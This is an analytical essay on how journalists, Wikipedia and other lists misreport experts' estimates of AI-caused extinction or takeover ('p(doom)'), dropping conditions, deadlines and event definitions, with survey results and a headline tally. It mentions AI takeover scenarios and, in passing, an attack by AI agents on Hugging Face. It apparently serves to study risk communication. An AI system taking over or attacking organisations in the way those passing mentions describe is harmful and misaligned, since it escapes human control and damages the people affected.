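Jack Clark used a similar phrase in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026. He thought it important to be clear that the danger remained, and said that in some plausible scenarios AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet". NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* kept both the chance and the outcome he described, and is hard to fault as a report. But "non-zero" rules out only complete certainty that AI is safe, so Clark had claimed very little, and the words "kill everyone" make the headline read like a forecast.

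The summary at the top of NDTV's page, which AI generated and the newsroom reviewed, made his remark milder. It refers to AI's "non-zero risk of causing global catastrophic harm" rather than to extinction. Most swaps go the other way, from a vague catastrophe to extinction.

### Ranges that aren't ranges

The table lists Holden Karnofsky, who formerly ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, at 10–90%. The numbers come from his August 2022 thought experiment about how developers might align transformative AI if it arrived very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. He was describing how confident other people could reasonably be. His own estimate might have been 15% or 85%, or he might not have settled on one.

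Seven months later Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed him at 50%, "on a somewhat related question", and Christiano at 10–20%. Both men have different figures on Wikipedia, where Christiano's is 50%. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, also has 10–90% in the Wikipedia table. His row has no footnote, so a reader can't tell whether he was giving his own range or, like Karnofsky, setting limits on other people's.

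Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, is listed at 5–50%, from an interview that the table dates to October 2026. According to the footnote, the figure depends on "the definition of doom" and includes "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" with AI playing a causal role. The range is therefore wide at least partly because the question can be read in different ways. Astral Codex Ten gave his estimate as 2% in 2023. He may have become much more worried since then, or he may have answered a broader question.

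Wikipedia's table lists Shane Legg's estimate as about 5–50% and dates it 23 May 2025, but he gave it in May 2011. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, was answering questions about AI risk on LessWrong and gave his odds as "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The reference shows that the 2025 date is when an editor consulted the page. A reader would think that Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist had recently assessed the risk of current systems, but he gave the answer three years before Google bought DeepMind and more than a decade before ChatGPT.

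Replacing "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" with "5–50%" also changed the meaning. The speaker seems to have named two very different numbers to show that he didn't know the odds, but the dash makes them look like an interval that he worked out and would defend at both ends.

Elon Musk's figure varies more from report to report than anyone else's:

| Where | Musk's odds |
|---|---|
| TechSpot, quoting Hinton in April 2025 | 10 to 20% |
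| Axios, 2025 and 2026 | "as high as 20%" |
| Scribner, 2026 | "around 20%" |
| Windows Central | 20% |
| Wikipedia's table | about 10–30%, undated |

All of these include 20%, but it is the top of the first range and the middle of the last. The reports are probably describing different remarks, since Musk has spoken about the subject often. But none of them dates the remark behind its figure, so a reader can't tell whether he grew more pessimistic or reporters rounded the same comment differently.

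The event that his odds refer to also varies. Hinton cited him for the chance that AI will "take over". Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* gave his 20% as the chance that AI will end humanity, and noted that he thinks AI is worth exploring anyway.

### How compiled lists are made and copied

Most of these figures reached the public through lists. The one on Astral Codex Ten was part of an essay, so it had room for qualifiers such as "on a somewhat related question" and "seems to think". But it introduced its figures with a remark about people who do and don't put the risk of human extinction at zero. Christiano's 10–20% appeared a few lines later, though he has used that range for a takeover that leaves many or most people dead.

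Wikipedia's table listed 39 people in autumn 2026. Each row had a name, a picture, a figure, a date, a note and a reference. The note described the person's career, so any explanation of the estimate had to go in a footnote to the figure. Thirteen figures had one. Only Hinton's cell contained its own explanation, which labelled his all-things-considered estimate and his independent impression. The other 25 figures had no explanation of the event, the period or the condition.

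Where footnotes exist, they are often good, and they hold most of what a careful reader needs:

| Person | Figure | What the footnote adds |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | only if someone creates artificial superintelligence; reflects his personal uncertainty |
| Evan Hubinger | >10% | extinction, within a decade of 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | an irreversibly damaged future within ten years of powerful AI; about 20% each for extinction and takeover |
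| Dan Hendrycks | >80% | up from about 20% two years earlier |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | his remark about other people's confidence |
| Yann LeCun | <0.01% | less likely than an asteroid |

The footnote to Geoffrey Irving's estimate matters because his 50%, from October 2026, is conditional on someone creating superintelligence. Irving is a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. If he thought there was a 40% chance that anyone would ever create superintelligence, his overall odds of extinction from it would be 20%. If he thought it was nearly certain, they would stay close to 50%. Someone who reports his estimate as 50% without the condition is therefore attributing the second view to him.

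The footnote on Christiano's estimate mistakenly says "human extinction" where he wrote that most humans die. The difference may be small for deaths from causes other than AI takeover, because he told a reader that he had been imprecise and thought the odds of most people dying from those causes were close to the odds of extinction. He didn't say the same about takeovers, which account for more than half of his 20% estimate.

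The date column mixes several kinds of date. Hubinger's is the day he posted, Christiano's is the day of the Independent's article, six days after the post that explains his number, and Legg's is the day someone looked up the source. Nine people, including Musk, have no date. The column also can't show whether a later statement has replaced an old one. An editor consulted Christiano's 2023 post on 7 October 2026, a month after he published his 4% and 15% estimates, but the table still listed him at 50%. Keeping the 50% is defensible because it was given for a different question from the newer estimates, but it is no longer his latest statement on AI risk.

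A list of estimates loses more information each time someone copies it. Windows Central illustrated its article with a "List of P(doom) values from r/ChatGPT", a Reddit forum about the chatbot. The article is about the probability of AI "ending humanity", so its readers would take every number on the list as an estimate of that, whatever each person had been asked. Axios linked to PauseAI's list, which at least lets readers see the whole list, while a copied figure gives them no link to follow.

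A reporter also cannot correct a copied figure by guessing how much of "doom" is extinction, because the proportion differs so much between people. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the podcast *Doom Debates* in August 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he saw at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. Extinction is therefore at least three-quarters of his figure. Christiano's proportion in 2023 was at most 43%, even if every scenario in which most people die ended in extinction. Wikipedia's table shows 12% for Buterin and 50% for Christiano.

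## Which numbers do journalists put side by side, and do they measure the same thing?

News articles about AI risk often quote several people's odds in a row, which encourages readers to compare them. Writers tend to pick one short definition of p(doom), often the most severe, and apply it to figures that people gave for different events.

An early example is Kevin Roose's December 2023 New York Times article, *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*. Roose called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic" and listed estimates of 10% to 25% for Amodei, 15% for Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, and 5% to 50% for Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive. Roose defined p(doom) as the chance that AI kills everyone or causes another cataclysm that threatens human survival. That definition was broad enough to fit Amodei's words about civilisation, but readers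 could not tell whether Amodei and Khan were giving odds for the same disasters.

### "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5"

In June 2025 the Axios column "What if they're right?" reported that Musk had put the risk that AI could destroy the world "as high as 20%". It then defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and concluded that Musk "would" put his p(doom) as high as 20%. The word "would" shows that Axios was applying its own definition to his remark. The column also said that Amodei had put p(doom) "in the same neighborhood" at 10% to 25%, although Amodei's range wasn't for extinction.

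Axios next cited Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who had just appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. Pichai gave no percentage. Axios quoted him as optimistic about "the p(doom) scenarios", though he thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally to prevent a catastrophe.

Pichai seems to have used "underlying risk" to mean the danger before people respond to it. Someone could put that danger at 30%, think there is a 90% chance that people remove it in time, and end up with overall odds of 3%. Pichai gave neither number, so we can't infer his p(doom) from "pretty high", though his optimism suggests it was a good deal lower than the underlying risk.

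Axios concluded that "the very makers of AI" see "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species". These are the statements behind that conclusion, with the missing parts restored:

| Person | Figure in the column | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | as high as 20% | AI destroying the world (Axios's paraphrase) | none reported | none reported |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | none reported | none reported |
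| Lex Fridman | about 10% | apparently, AI ever killing us | none | none reported |
| Sundar Pichai | no figure; "pretty high" | the "underlying risk" | none reported | apparently, that people don't act to reduce it |

Fridman has worked as an AI researcher, but he is best known as a podcaster and doesn't run a company that builds AI. That leaves two AI makers with stated odds, and only Musk's were for anything close to human extinction. The column also quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman on building "a brain for the world" but gave no odds from him.

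Axios's range of 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 matches none of the individual estimates. The 1 in 10 may have come from Fridman or from the bottom of Amodei's range, and the 1 in 5 from Musk. The conclusion leaves out the top of Amodei's range, 1 in 4, so it understates his percentage. It also overstates the harm he was describing.

Axios could have written that Musk and Amodei see a 10% to 25% chance of disaster on a scale that threatens civilisation. That would have been alarming enough to support the column's argument that readers should take the warnings seriously. Its next question, whether readers would board a plane at those odds, would have been just as effective.

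### Two lists on one day

Axios's two articles of 9 September 2026 gave quite different impressions of how much experts agree. The one on the extinction debate listed Hubinger, Hinton, Musk and Amodei, whose odds or minimum odds all fell between 10% and 25%, so a reader would think that experts broadly agree. In the other, Scribner left Hubinger out of his list of odds but added Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which would give the impression that experts agree about almost nothing.

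Both lists mix odds of different events. In the first article, Hubinger's and Hinton's odds were for extinction, though only Hubinger's had a deadline. Axios reported in the next sentence that Musk "has put the risk as high as 20%", so "the risk" appears to mean extinction too. Amodei's 25%, which came last, wasn't for extinction. Axios correctly explained that "doom" is a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, but only a few lines after giving the numbers.

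According to a footnote in Wikipedia's table, Yampolskiy's figure covers only the next 100 years, a limit Scribner didn't mention. The figure also varies by source. Wikipedia gives 99.9% to 99.999999%, and a research paper, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), gives 99.9%. These small differences in percentage imply very different odds of survival, from 1 in 1,000 at 99.9% to 1 in 10,000 at 99.99% and 1 in 100 million at the top of Wikipedia's range.

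International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* explicitly argues for putting such estimates side by side. It lists Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, Amodei's range and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty, then calls them "different numbers on the same claim", which is that "the default trajectory is not safe". Anyone who sees a 10% chance of either extinction or the collapse of civilisation will probably agree that the current path is unsafe. But readers also use the numbers to judge how likely they are to die, and for that purpose extinction and the collapse of civilisation are different claims. The article does label Amodei's range as odds of "civilizational catastrophe".

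### A table in an article against p(doom)

Amanda Shendruk, a sceptic, also compared figures that measure different things in her newsletter Not-Ship. She defined p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, then gave a table of five people: Altman at more than 0%, Amodei at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at more than 80%, and Yudkowsky at more than 95%. Amodei's figure wasn't for extinction, and Yudkowsky's depends on companies building superhuman AI with present methods, which he argues would kill everyone.

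Shendruk argued that the numbers are hunches, and that it "makes sense" for hunches to be "all over the place". The wide spread gives less support to her argument than she thought, because some of it comes from people answering different questions. But different definitions can't explain the whole spread. Even if Amodei thought every catastrophe he had in mind would kill everyone, his odds of extinction would be at most 25%, far below Yudkowsky's.

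She also left out everyone who puts the risk close to zero, though including them would have helped her case. The lowest figure in her table is Altman's "more than 0%". Wikipedia's list has the same five figures, but it also includes Marc Andreessen at 0% and Grady Booch at about 0%.

### A million deaths or everyone

Scribner's article, headlined "Here's how AI could kill us all", included a bar chart of experts' estimates of "catastrophic harm" for 2025 to 2030. The highest bar was 21.5%, for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, followed by 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. The lowest was 12.8%, for false information. The text around the chart didn't explain how much harm counted as catastrophic.

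NDTV reported the threshold in an article headlined "Will AI End Humanity?". An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, even if nobody died. Someone who saw the 21.5% bar in an article about human extinction, a few paragraphs above Musk's "around 20%", could easily take them for two estimates of the same thing.

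The estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts typically give estimates, see how the group answered and can then revise their own. Its 272 participants included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. To qualify, they needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research. The organisers could track responses for two of their recruitment channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The participants considered harms including physical injury, damage to infrastructure, financial loss, and damage to rights and democracy.

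They also estimated the risks under different scenarios, including one in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The Axios chart showed only the "current business path". Its label included that condition and the deadline, which is more than Axios gave for most of the individuals' odds, but it didn't make the event clear.

NDTV put Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade, next to the study's estimate, which it reported as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if people don't introduce more safeguards. It introduced the study's figure by saying "not all estimates are that alarming". The percentages are the same, so this remark makes sense only if readers notice that the events differ, a difference NDTV had explained. NDTV's 10% is lower than every bar described in Axios's chart, which gave separate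 odds for each type of risk, so the two reports probably used different results from the study.

### Who gets into the list

The table shows whose odds appeared in each article.

| Article | People with odds or a comparison | Group estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, June 2025 | Musk, Amodei, Fridman | none |
| Axios, September 2026, on the extinction debate | Hubinger, Hinton, Musk, Amodei | none |
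| Scribner, September 2026 | Yampolskiy, LeCun, Musk, Amodei, Hinton | 272 experts on catastrophic harm |
| Shendruk, September 2026 | Altman, Amodei, Musk, Hendrycks, Yudkowsky | forecasting tournament on extinction |
| NDTV, September 2026 | Hinton | 272 experts on catastrophic harm |

Musk and Amodei appear in four of the five, while Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly given 20% in 2023, appears in none. Journalists seem to choose people more for their fame and convenient quotations than for their knowledge of the subject. Each appearance makes a person's figure easier for the next reporter to find, as do compiled lists, which often omit the event and conditions the figure refers to.

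Only people who have named a number can appear in a list of these odds, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to have named one. A researcher who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction is silly has little reason to work out a probability, and interviewers have little reason to ask for it. LeCun is an exception because he is famous for disagreeing with Hinton and Bengio. He often represents everyone who shares his view, however many there are.

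*The AI Risk Spectrum* shows how lopsided a list of individual estimates can be. It lists eleven people, from Yampolskiy at 99.9% to LeCun at less than 0.01%, and everyone but LeCun has an estimate of at least 10% or a range that starts there. When AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The paper prints a survey average next to its list, which is better than printing the list alone, and warns that definitions of "doom" vary.

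If a list of estimates runs from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, then 10% to 25% looks moderate, because readers assume that reasonable people fall between the extremes. Yet those figures are two to five times the survey's median of 5%. Leaving out Yampolskiy and LeCun, who are at the extremes, would hide a real disagreement. But when a journalist gives each of them as much space as the views of thousands, readers can't tell how common each position is.

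Researchers make some of the same mistakes when they copy figures from lists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Wikipedia's table as experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but the paper's footnote quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, "existentially catastrophic outcomes". The paper also lists Hinton at 50% and omits his lower, all-things-considered estimate.

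*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more careful and quotes both Amodei and Bengio. However, it cites Bengio's 20% estimate to support a claim about catastrophe from misaligned AI, which is only part of what his estimate covers.

### What AI Impacts asked

A survey avoids some of these problems by putting the same question to many people. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses. It asked about extremely bad outcomes in four ways and assigned the last three questions below at random, so that each person saw only one of them:

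| What researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", assuming someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
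| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, while a few very high answers can pull up the mean. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 56%, the median would be 5% and the mean 14.4%, the same as in the last row. So "the typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers say 14.4% on average" are both true, and a writer can make the field look calm or frightened by choosing between them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* used the mean and called it "extinction risk", although the question also covered severe disempowerment.

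The third row is odd because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so no one could consistently think it the more likely of the two. But different people answered each version of the question. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, found the same pattern in the previous survey and suggested that the median was close to the point where answers switch from 5% to 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion there can double the median.

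Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* combined two of these questions. It opens by reporting that leading scientists see a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the 5% came from the questions that didn't mention loss of control. The median for loss of control was 10%. Gizmodo also left out disempowerment, and its headline makes the median of widely varying answers sound like a joint finding.

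### "Half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which criticizes the technology industry, told an audience that 50% of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". BroBible quoted him in *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go*. The claim came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which 738 researchers answered.

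That survey contains two possible sources for the "half". Grace reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, which rounds to half. She also reported a median of 10% on the loss-of-control question, which only 162 people answered, so at least half of them gave 10% or more. Harris's wording matches the second question almost exactly, so that is the more likely source.

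The sample of 162 is less of a problem than it seems, because AI Impacts chose those people at random from its respondents, and a result of 50% from a sample that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The 2023 survey had a similar result with four times as many people. Across its three extinction questions, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The highest share must be for the loss-of-control question, the only one with a median of 10%.

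Harris's claim therefore had a sound basis, but he dropped the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents may have mainly had in mind a future in which people survive without power, and the answers don't show how many. He also chose the wording that produced the highest figures. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the question about extremely bad outcomes. It would be accurate to say that about half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of losing control of AI with consequences as bad as extinction.

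BroBible's headline then dropped the 10%, leaving only the claim that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. This sounds worse but understates the result. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, so about three-quarters thought it could happen.

### Can the surveys be trusted?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported doubts about who had answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that it left out the leading venues for AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation. She thought people might be more likely to reply if they had fewer emails to answer or a stronger wish to be heard.

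AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to this kind of criticism. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023, and the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that it would include extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from people who were already worried about AI, but it doesn't answer Mitchell's complaint about the choice of venues, and a representative group of researchers could still be wrong. AI Impacts acknowledges that the forecasts are rough estimates, but argues that they disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

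The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. Karger and colleagues (2023) found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw examples of low-probability events gave much lower odds. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but their interviewers also phrase the question in different ways. If wording can have such a large effect, we can't learn much from comparing what Musk told one person with what Amodei told another.

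### Newer results

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of humanity's extinction, says a former researcher at major AI labs"), in SMARTmania, reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18% for the chance of extinction or permanent severe disempowerment. The question had 1,489 answers, and about a tenth of the people contacted took part.

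The median appears to have doubled, from 5% to 10%. But if this is the general version of the question, which is likely because about that many people answered it in 2023, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%. A modest increase in concern could explain both changes. The answers were also almost two years old by September 2026, so they don't show what researchers think now. A newspaper would be wrong to report them as a response to AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 or to Coxon's resignation.

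SMARTmania put the survey at the end of an article about interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit organisation, held with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. The article gives the odds of extinction as roughly a coin toss for Geoffrey Irving and no less than 10% for Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. It explains that Palisade mostly approached its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, but it omits that Irving's odds assume someone creates superintelligence. Readers can still compare a few selected insiders with a much larger group, which they could not do for odds of extinction in any of the three Axios articles.

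In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 169 experts and forecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Shendruk, answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, and the highest group median was 4.75%, among general experts on existential risk. She added that nothing since had matched the scale of this exercise, but the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose caveats she quoted two paragraphs later, had 16 times as many participants. She may have meant the depth of the 2022 exercise.

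The institute's event and deadline were clear, and its median was lower than the odds that the best-known people Axios named gave for events that included milder outcomes. News stories could use the median as a benchmark for claims about extinction, although it is out of date because it predates GPT-4.

In September 2026, Bloomberg used a newer survey by the institute. The headline of the Greek version on Insider.gr is a question about whether we will all die from AI. The article's answer is "probably not", though it describes the odds as still worryingly high. In the survey, which it ran in late spring, the institute asked forecasters for the probability of an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That would be more than 800 million people, but the rest of humanity could survive. The forecasters all answered the same precisely worded question, but Bloomberg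 used their answers to address a different one, whether AI will kill everyone.

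## How often is the framing "X percent chance AI kills us all"?

No published study seems to have counted how often news stories give a percentage chance that AI will kill everyone. Researchers have counted, for example, articles that mention existential risk or use the word "apocalypse", and their results suggest that extinction was a minor theme in AI news, at least until late 2024. In a small tally of 21 headlines about statements by Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger, seven combined a percentage with extinction. Five of those seven were about Hubinger's estimate, and only one of the five gave his deadline correctly.

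### What researchers have counted

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the closest published count. It covers English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described negative effects of AI, summarised each effect and assigned it to a category. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of these 16,312 articles. Half of the 16,312 covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception.

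Existential risk is an even smaller part of AI news as a whole. The 1,180 articles make up about 2.8% of the 42,853 whose text the researchers started with.

These figures overstate how many stories predicted extinction. The category includes human extinction, but also loss of control that leads to war, and AI systems that work against human interests. An article counted if any effect it described fell into the category, so a long story about jobs with one sentence on extinction counted as much as one entirely about extinction. The researchers didn't code headlines, probabilities or deadlines, so their data can't show how many of the 1,180 articles gave odds.

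The model also made mistakes. The researchers compared its choices with their own on 1,060 examples and kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases they had identified. In a few categories, only about 60% to 65% of its choices matched theirs. Missed cases lower a category's count and wrong inclusions raise it, so the errors partly cancel out, but 7.24% is less precise than it looks. The researchers could also retrieve only 26% of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls, sign-up walls and missing pages.

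The choice of categories can change the result a great deal. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a different list of risks, which has no category for extinction. Extinction falls under "system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of American articles on AI's harms and 21.4% of Israeli ones. That category also covers chatbots with safeguards that are easy to break, so we can't tell how many of these articles are about extinction.

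Both papers suggest that existential risk is a more common theme in right-leaning outlets. In the 27-country sample, it appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. Among American articles in the safety category, right-leaning outlets focused on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable systems.

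Word counts cover a longer period but give less detail about what each story claimed. Two scholars writing for The Conversation searched the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post from 1980 to 2023 for "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic". After removing articles about religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI hardly appeared before 2016, but in 2023 it overtook nuclear war for the first time. This shows that newspapers increasingly discussed AI in apocalyptic language, compared with other dangers, but not what share of AI stories used such language. An article containing the word could also be quoting someone who thinks the fear is silly. A search of the news database Nexis, described in a University of Nottingham blog post, found more than 2,000 English-language items on AI and existential risk since 2005,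 about 200 of them in UK newspapers, but it also didn't measure what share of all AI coverage they made up.

Studies of tone found that coverage became more worried after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before the launch and the six months after. It used software to detect words that evoke situations such as a warning or a risk. Warnings took up a much larger share of the later coverage, and vague references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" became more common. These references are very different from "X percent chance AI kills us all", which names both an outcome and a probability.

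Only a few researchers have focused on headlines. Roe and Perkins, in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, studied 671 UK headlines from January to May 2023, a period that includes Hinton's "not inconceivable" interview. They drew themes from their reading instead of counting features chosen beforehand, and found a sometimes paradoxical mixture of promise and danger. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) used headlines from European and American newspapers to build an index of "AI anxiety", the feeling that AI is opaque and independent of humans. A headline could score highly on that index without mentioning death. Horvathova's master's thesis for the London School of Economics studied AI as an existential risk in UK news, but she read selected articles closely and didn't count them.

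Other work suggests that alarming stories are the exception. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found that news coverage of AI was largely positive and framed in economic terms. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, 2026) analysed 208 articles from the same three American newspapers as the study in The Conversation. The articles were cautious in tone and emphasised everyday uses over speculative futures. They date from the year before generative AI took off, so they can't show how newspapers handled Coxon's resignation.

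*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI. One of the earlier studies it describes sorted AI news into four narratives, including existential risk. None of this work distinguishes "AI could kill us all" from "there is a 10% chance that AI kills us all". The 27-country sample also ends two months before Hinton's *Today* interview, so it misses all four statements in the tally below.

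### A tally of 21 headlines

The tally covers English-language headlines about Hinton's *Today* interview in December 2024, Amodei's answer at the Axios summit in September 2025, Hubinger's post of 8 September 2026 and Hinton's *Newsnight* interview the next day. Each outlet counts once per statement, and a reprint counts as the original, so the Irish Examiner headline counts as the Guardian's and the Consumers' Association of Penang headline as one from Common Dreams, an American news site.

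Four web searches found the headlines for the *Today* interview. Each search combined Hinton's name with phrases such as "wipe out humanity" and "human extinction". The two searches for Amodei both used his name and "25% chance". One added "really, really badly", and the other added "destroys humanity" and "end of humanity".

The columns for the two statements from September 2026 are incomplete because they are not based on a dedicated search. The nine headlines about Hubinger come from the stories discussed earlier in connection with his estimate, and some may have appeared after 10 September. They are from Axios, Tom's Hardware, the Western Standard, Red Hot Cyber, SFist, Auton AI News, KTSM, Eastern Eye and the Los Angeles Times. The only *Newsnight* headline is The Poke's, about Victoria Derbyshire's reaction.

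"Extinction" in the table includes phrases such as "wipe out humanity" and "destroy humanity". "Speaker's own words" applies only where those words don't mean that everyone dies. A deadline counts as changed if the headline altered the speaker's deadline or added one the speaker hadn't given in the quoted remarks.

| What the headline contained | Hinton, *Today* | Amodei, Axios summit | Hubinger, X | Hinton, *Newsnight* |
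|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines counted | 8 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Event: extinction | 7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Event: catastrophe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Event: speaker's own words | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Event: something else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Figure: a range | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Figure: "more than" or "over" 10% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Figure: a single number | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Figure: upper end of a range given in the remarks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
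| Figure: none | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Deadline: kept | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Deadline: changed or added | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadline: absent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Speaker: named | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Speaker: job or nickname only | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Speaker: someone else, or nobody | 0 | 0 | 2 wrong, 2 nobody | 1 nobody |
| Both a percentage and extinction | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Most headlines about the *Today* interview gave an outcome but no odds. HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years* is typical. The story opens with an assurance that it is "not as alarmist as you might think" and gives the 10% to 20% in the next sentence, but someone who read only the headline wouldn't learn that Hinton thought humanity would probably survive. Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* also refers to the "human extinction risk" without giving its size.

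Only NDTV and DY365, an Indian news outlet, put his range in the headline. DY365's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns of 10–20% Risk of Human Extinction* (2024) also included the 30 years, which made it the most complete of the eight headlines and the most misleading about what he had said. According to NDTV, when the presenters asked whether the odds had gone up, Hinton replied, "If anything." DY365 quotes him as saying, "If anything, the odds have increased," which adds the presenter's suggestion to his reply.

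A headline can also name a different outcome from the story below it. Macao News has "catastrophe" in its headline and AI "destroying humanity" in its first sentence. The English edition of the Greek newspaper Proto Thema does the reverse in *Terrifying warning from the "godfather" of AI*, with "destroy humanity" in the headline and a 10% to 20% chance of "catastrophic consequences" in the text. If the tally used the body of each story, both outlets would move to a different row.

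The three Amodei headlines came from Axios, TechRadar and Windows Central, and only Windows Central's left out his own phrase. Neither search found a headline that described the 25% as a chance of extinction, although one search used terms chosen to find such headlines. Three headlines are too few to show that none exist.

### Where the changes entered

The next table lists each kind of change and the stage where it entered. A headline can appear in several rows, and Auton AI News's headline about Coxon and 2030 appears in three.

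| Change | Headlines | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's answer became a statement about extinction | 7 | the presenter's question about an "AI apocalypse", then the Guardian's wording |
| Hinton's odds acquired a 30-year deadline | 5 | first report, the Guardian |
| Hinton's "apocalypse" became a catastrophe | 1 | headline |
| Amodei's 25% became the chance of job losses and security risks | 1 | headline |
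| Hubinger's "more than 10%" became 10% | 3 | headline in two cases, the story in one |
| Hubinger's ten years became "by 2030" or "soon" | 2 | headline |
| Hubinger's claim went to Coxon or to AI companies | 2 | headline |

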